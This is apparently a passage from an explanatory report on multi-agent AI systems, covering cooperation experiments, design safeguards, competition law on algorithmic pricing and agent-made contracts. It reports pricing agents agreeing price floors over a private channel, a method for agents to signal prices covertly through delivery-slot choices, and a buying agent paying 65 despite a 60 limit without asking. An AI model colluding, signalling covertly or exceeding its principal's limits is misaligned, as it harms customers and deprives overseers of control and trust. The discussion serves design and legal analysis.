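The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more gradually replaced the others. Without any method in place, this removed the few agents that cooperated, but with one it removed agents that failed to cooperate, such as GPT-4o, which often didn't delegate even when delegating was clearly best. Competition between models can therefore support cooperation if the rules reward cooperation.

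Reputation worked poorly because the models misused the records. They were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Adding information about the partner's earlier partners made results worse. These models would gain little from a marketplace's rating system unless it came with clearer instructions on how to respond to ratings.

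Contracts produced the highest average, but the gains were uneven. One version of Gemini earned 114%, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude earned 56%, partly because it was sometimes too generous. The games were also much simpler than most business dealings, because every agent knew all the payoffs and the software carried out every contract. Agents in real dealings would need a payment service or a court to carry out their contracts, and a way to establish who had broken the terms.

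### Interfaces, owners and version checks

Agents that build or run a system together need protection against each other's wrong assumptions. Payments would not help them much, because they often want the same result.

An agreed interface specifies what one part of a program must supply to another, including names, units and the type of each result. Such an interface works best when software enforces it. If the two agents from the earlier example had shared an automatic test that checked for orders in a dictionary, the agent that returned a list would have seen the error at once. In the example of the price service that kept outdated copies, an agent might not read a written rule that all updates must go through one function, but a database that rejects direct changes would have stopped the second agent from breaking that rule.

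Giving each part of a system an owner settles who decides when two requests clash. The agents in Mediratta's study succeeded more often when they put one agent in charge of the disputed code. But the other agents have to wait for the owner. Ownership also does little to prevent errors between parts, so owners still need to agree on interfaces.

A version check protects work that several agents may change:

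1. An agent reads a file and notes that it is version 7.
2. When it saves its changes, it sends the number 7 along with them.
3. The system accepts the changes only if the file is still at version 7. Otherwise, the agent has to read the file again and adapt its work.

The system must compare versions and save the change in one step. The first Enactor in the AWS outage left too long a gap between the two. Even a perfect version check would miss the price-service error, because the two agents changed different pieces of code. A slow agent may also never get its changes in if others keep updating the file. Locking the file solves that problem but makes the others wait, and the lock has to expire in case its holder crashes.

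### Delays and automatic halts

When many agents retry a failed request at the same moment, they collide again, so each should wait a random delay first. If ten agents all retry in the same second on a server that accepts one job per second, one gets through. If each picks a random second from the next 20, about eight get through. The delay has to be truly random, because copies of one model that choose their own waiting times may choose the same one.

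A cap on a program's sales can stop runaway growth in trading volume when slowing its reactions would not. In the simplified model of the Flash Crash, volume grew without limit once each contract changed hands more than 11 times a minute. A program that responded to the average volume of the last ten minutes would slow that growth but not stop it. A cap of C contracts a minute would stop it, because if each contract changes hands m times, the program's sales can add no more than m × C to the volume.

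An automatic halt stops a process that crosses a limit, for example when a price falls too fast or a plan would leave an internet address without servers. Reid and colleagues warn that groups of agents can overwhelm human oversight faster than people can step in, so halts have to be automatic. But halts can also cause damage, as in the AWS outage, when automatic health checks took working equipment out of service. A system that removes faulty parts therefore also needs a limit on how much it may remove at once.

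### Tools that help agents cooperate also help them collude

Anderson expects it to be hard to get cooperation among agents without also getting collusion. For example, the contract for the shared quota could also help sellers collude. If the two sellers in the collusion table, who face the same payoffs, sign a version that makes a seller pay 5 for undercutting, both will charge the high price, and their customers' gain will fall from 25 to 5. The contract works even if the sellers meet only once, so they would no longer need patience or the threat of a price war. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support this kind of collusion. A payment service could refuse price-dependent contracts between competing sellers, but it would have to know that they compete.

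Memory can help agents collude or cooperate. Hiding a rival's past prices from one agent weakened collusion in Keppo's experiments. But agents that share a lake need to remember who overfished in order to respond. Past prices are also hard for a marketplace to hide, because sellers can record the current prices that customers need to see.

Communication is the hardest tool to restrict because it can help agents both cooperate and collude. Talking reduced overfishing in Piatti's lake, but a private channel let Anthropic's sellers agree on price floors. A company that runs all the agents can let them talk freely while monitoring their messages. A marketplace for competing firms' agents could replace open conversation with forms limited to fields such as quantity, message format and delivery slot.

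Agents can signal to each other even through a form. If 16 delivery slots suit both sides equally well, an agent can use its choice of slot to tell a rival which of the 15 prices in Calvano's simulation to charge. The marketplace could prevent this by assigning the slots itself, but then the two sides could no longer use the form to agree on a delivery time that suits them both.

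## Who is legally responsible for what agents agree or do in concert?

Competition law in the United States and the European Union applies far more easily to an agent that tells a rival which price to charge than to one that only reads the rival's public price list, even though customers may end up paying the same in both cases. An agent that picks a delivery slot to tell a rival the price is communicating, even if it only fills in a form.

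### Why courts look for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition, and British law uses similar wording. All three require proof that the firms coordinated, directly or through a go-between, and a high price alone does not prove that.

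The reason for this is practical. A shop can't help seeing what its rivals charge, and a sensible shop takes it into account, but it can refrain from promising a rival that it won't undercut. EU courts accept that firms may adapt intelligently to their competitors' conduct, and US courts accept similar pricing that results from watching competitors.

Suppose the agents of two of the four headphone shops agree by message never to charge less than 50. If human managers agreed to this, it would be price fixing, which US courts treat as illegal "per se", meaning that nobody has to prove it raised prices. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's direction or control. An EU shop would therefore probably be legally responsible for its agent's promise even if no employee had read the messages. US law is less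 certain, because a court would have to decide whether a firm can join a conspiracy through software when nobody at the firm knew about it. A manager who reads the messages and leaves the agent running has a much weaker defence.

Legal responsibility is easier to assign when people make the agreement and software carries it out. In 2016 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod, an online poster seller that had agreed with a rival not to undercut it on Amazon. Both companies used repricing software to carry out the agreement.

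If the agents instead learn to punish undercutting by watching prices alone, as Calvano's programs did, the shops have probably not broken US or EU law. Even if an auditor conclusively proved that the agents punish undercutting, that would not show a violation without evidence that the shops had planned it or signalled to each other.

### One pricing provider for many competitors

Most of the litigation concerns a situation between these two, in which competitors buy pricing software from the same company. RealPage sells software that calculates rents for apartment buildings. The US government sued it in August 2024 and later added six landlords as defendants. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software used landlords' private records, including signed leases and renewal offers, to recommend rents to their competitors. The department alleged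 two kinds of unlawful agreement, one to share this data and one to use software that the landlords knew was designed to align their prices.

The settlement changes how the software works:

- When it recommends a rent, it may use the landlord's own private data and public information, but not competitors' private data, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on competitors' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
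- Existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on such data may not distinguish areas within the country at all.
- RealPage may not require or reward acceptance of a recommended rent, or stop a landlord from overriding it.
- The government may inspect the code, and an outside monitor serves for three years.

One clause addresses a bias in the software, which could not go below a floor derived from competitors' rents but could exceed the corresponding ceiling. Under the clause, if the limits are $1,600 and $2,000 and the software may exceed the ceiling by 5%, to $2,100, it must also be free to go 5% below the floor, to $1,520.

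A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and WSOC-TV reports that North Carolina is pursuing its own case. Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 landlords. A court approved settlements in that case, according to a filing of 15 October (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A judge has ruled that five attorneys general may still seek fines and court orders but not damages for their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

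Because these cases settled, the courts have largely not tested the government's theory of agreement. Critics also object that the federal settlement still allows pricing based on public data. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, quoted by Common Dreams, called it a "sham settlement" for that reason. This matters for AI agents because the language models in Fish's experiment kept prices high without private data from their rivals.

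In the leading appeal decision, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests in Las Vegas had sued several hotels that licensed the same room-pricing software. The software's maker advertised that hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations. On 15 August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of the case.

The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves to follow the software. They argued instead that the hotels' separate licences had together raised prices. In the opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, the court compares the software to a market research firm. Several hotels might learn from the same firm that guests like to sleep late and start charging for late check-out, but each would still want to win guests from the others. Independent decisions to buy the same advice therefore do not restrain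 competition, even if prices rise.

The comparison holds if the software works out the best price for each hotel separately, but not if it sets every hotel's price to maximise their combined profit, because then no hotel is trying to take guests from another. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* warns that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny. That goes a little far, because the judges left two possibilities open in their footnotes. The result might have been different if the software had passed confidential data between hotels, the kind of sharing the government alleged against RealPage. The judges also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by handing binding pricing decisions to an outside company.

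The second opening could matter more for AI agents, which often set prices themselves instead of recommending them. For now, four shops that independently rent the same language model look much like the Las Vegas hotels, as long as the model's supplier doesn't carry one shop's data over to another. On 20 April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the hotel case, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*. The decision therefore stands, but it binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit. US agencies have taken a broader view. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) describes their argument that a proposal for joint action, followed by competitors signing up with the same provider, can be enough even if the competitors never agree directly with each other.

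In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's top court considered a Lithuanian travel booking system whose operator sent agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then built the cap into the software. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in collusion unless they distanced themselves, for example by objecting publicly or reporting it. Sending the message was not enough to prove that an agency had read it. A shop that learns its pricing provider is coordinating rivals therefore risks liability if it stays silent.

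### California and New York

Two states have passed laws aimed at shared pricing software. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", which it defines as a method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term. The data need not be confidential, so a model that four shops use to read each other's prices might qualify. But using such an algorithm is illegal only as part of a conspiracy, or if someone coerces another firm into adopting the recommended price or term.

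The law's other change, a lower pleading standard, may have more effect. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) explains that plaintiffs in federal court generally have to allege facts that exclude the possibility of independent action. Under AB 325, a complaint in California only has to make a conspiracy plausible. Plaintiffs usually haven't seen the defendants' logs when they file, and they can't demand them if the court dismisses the case.

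New York went further, though only for housing. Under the New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025), software performs a "coordinating function" if it collects rents or similar information from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly bases rents on such a recommendation is treated as having made an unlawful agreement, so nobody has to prove that landlords dealt with each other. The definition isn't limited to confidential data, and a court could read it to cover an agent that one landlord runs alone to study others' listings.

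The law took effect on 15 December 2025, but a federal judge has temporarily blocked enforcement of part of it. RealPage argued that the state was banning advice, in breach of the constitutional right to free speech, and the judge found the company "marginally" likely to win on this point, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that the attorney general has asked the judge to reconsider and that RealPage opposes the request.

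### Should agreement remain the test?

Harrington makes the best argument for banning certain algorithms. Courts look for communication between people because they cannot see the strategies in managers' heads. A pricing program's strategy can be tested, so a court could prohibit programs that reward high prices and punish undercutting, whether or not anyone agreed to use them. Others would go further and penalise the high prices themselves, since customers lose the same amount however the prices arose. But that would also penalise sellers whose agents had merely priced badly.

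Opponents reply that punishment can look identical to lawful competition, since a seller may also respond to a rival's price cut with its own without intending to punish anyone. Banning such responses would make ordinary price-following illegal and could deter price cuts that help customers. California legislators dropped a broader ban on algorithms that use competitors' private data, which Morgan Lewis interprets as a sign that they feared it would discourage innovation.

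A duty to test pricing agents and keep records avoids some of this difficulty, because it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which responses are harmful. Without records, nobody can reconstruct afterwards what an agent saw, which model version it ran on or which other prices it might have chosen. Regulators can demand some of this from a supplier, as the inspection terms in the RealPage settlement show. Of the three approaches, this is the easiest to justify now, although small sellers would need their software suppliers to do most of the testing and record-keeping. If the records prove purely tacit collusion, however, the firms may still go unpunished, and only a change in the law could close that gap.

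### When an agent makes a deal on its own

Other deals are lawful but not what the principal wanted. The bicycle buyer had told its agent to ask before paying more than 60, but the agent bought at 65 without asking. The buyer will probably still have to pay.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because software helped to form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Both laws treat the software more like a tool than a legal agent, and its user is generally responsible for the results. If a buyer privately tells its software to pay no more than 60, that limit doesn't protect the buyer against a seller who had no way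 of knowing about it.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a United Nations template that has no force until a country enacts it, sets out similar rules. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other side may not rely on an action that it knew, or should have known, the user could not reasonably have expected. A seller could therefore keep a sale at 65 but probably not one at 6,500, which anyone would recognise as an error.

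In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. A majority of Singapore's highest court held that the exchange had no right to reverse them. The judges considered what the winning side's programmer had known when writing the program, and found that the programmer had not known the other side would be trading by mistake. This test works better for programs that follow fixed rules than for language models, because nobody writes the rule that leads a model to make a particular offer.

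A cartel agreement is still unenforceable when AI agents make it. If two shops' agents sign a contract to keep the price of headphones at 50, either shop can ignore it, but both may still be liable for having made it.

### Whose logs would a court believe?

Suppose the buyer's log records its agent's offer as 56, while the seller's log records it as 65. Each firm controls its own log and could have changed it. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that no single organisation can fill.

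A digital signature would settle this dispute. The buyer's agent attaches to each message a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the seller holds a signed offer of 65, the buyer can't plausibly claim that its agent offered 56, unless someone stole the key. Each log entry can also include a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recorded the sanctions in their market experiment in a similar log, which the system could add to but not rewrite.

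A firm could still rewrite its whole log from some point onwards, so it would have to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider every day. This is safer than pooling the logs, which would give competitors the kind of confidential data at issue in the RealPage case. The outsider would see only the fingerprints, and a court could order the firm to produce the log entries, then check that they match the fingerprints.

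A signature identifies only a key, so someone has to keep a register of which company owns each key. Signatures don't show why an agent chose a price, or whether it also used a channel that nobody logged.

Signed records could also show a seller the most that the buyer's agent is authorised to pay. If the agent had to present a certificate with its limit of 60, the seller could hardly claim to have relied on an offer of 65. But the seller would then have every reason to demand the full 60. A separate approval service could avoid this by checking each deal against the buyer's private limit and signing only those within it. The seller would then learn that a deal is authorised, but not how much more the buyer would have paid.
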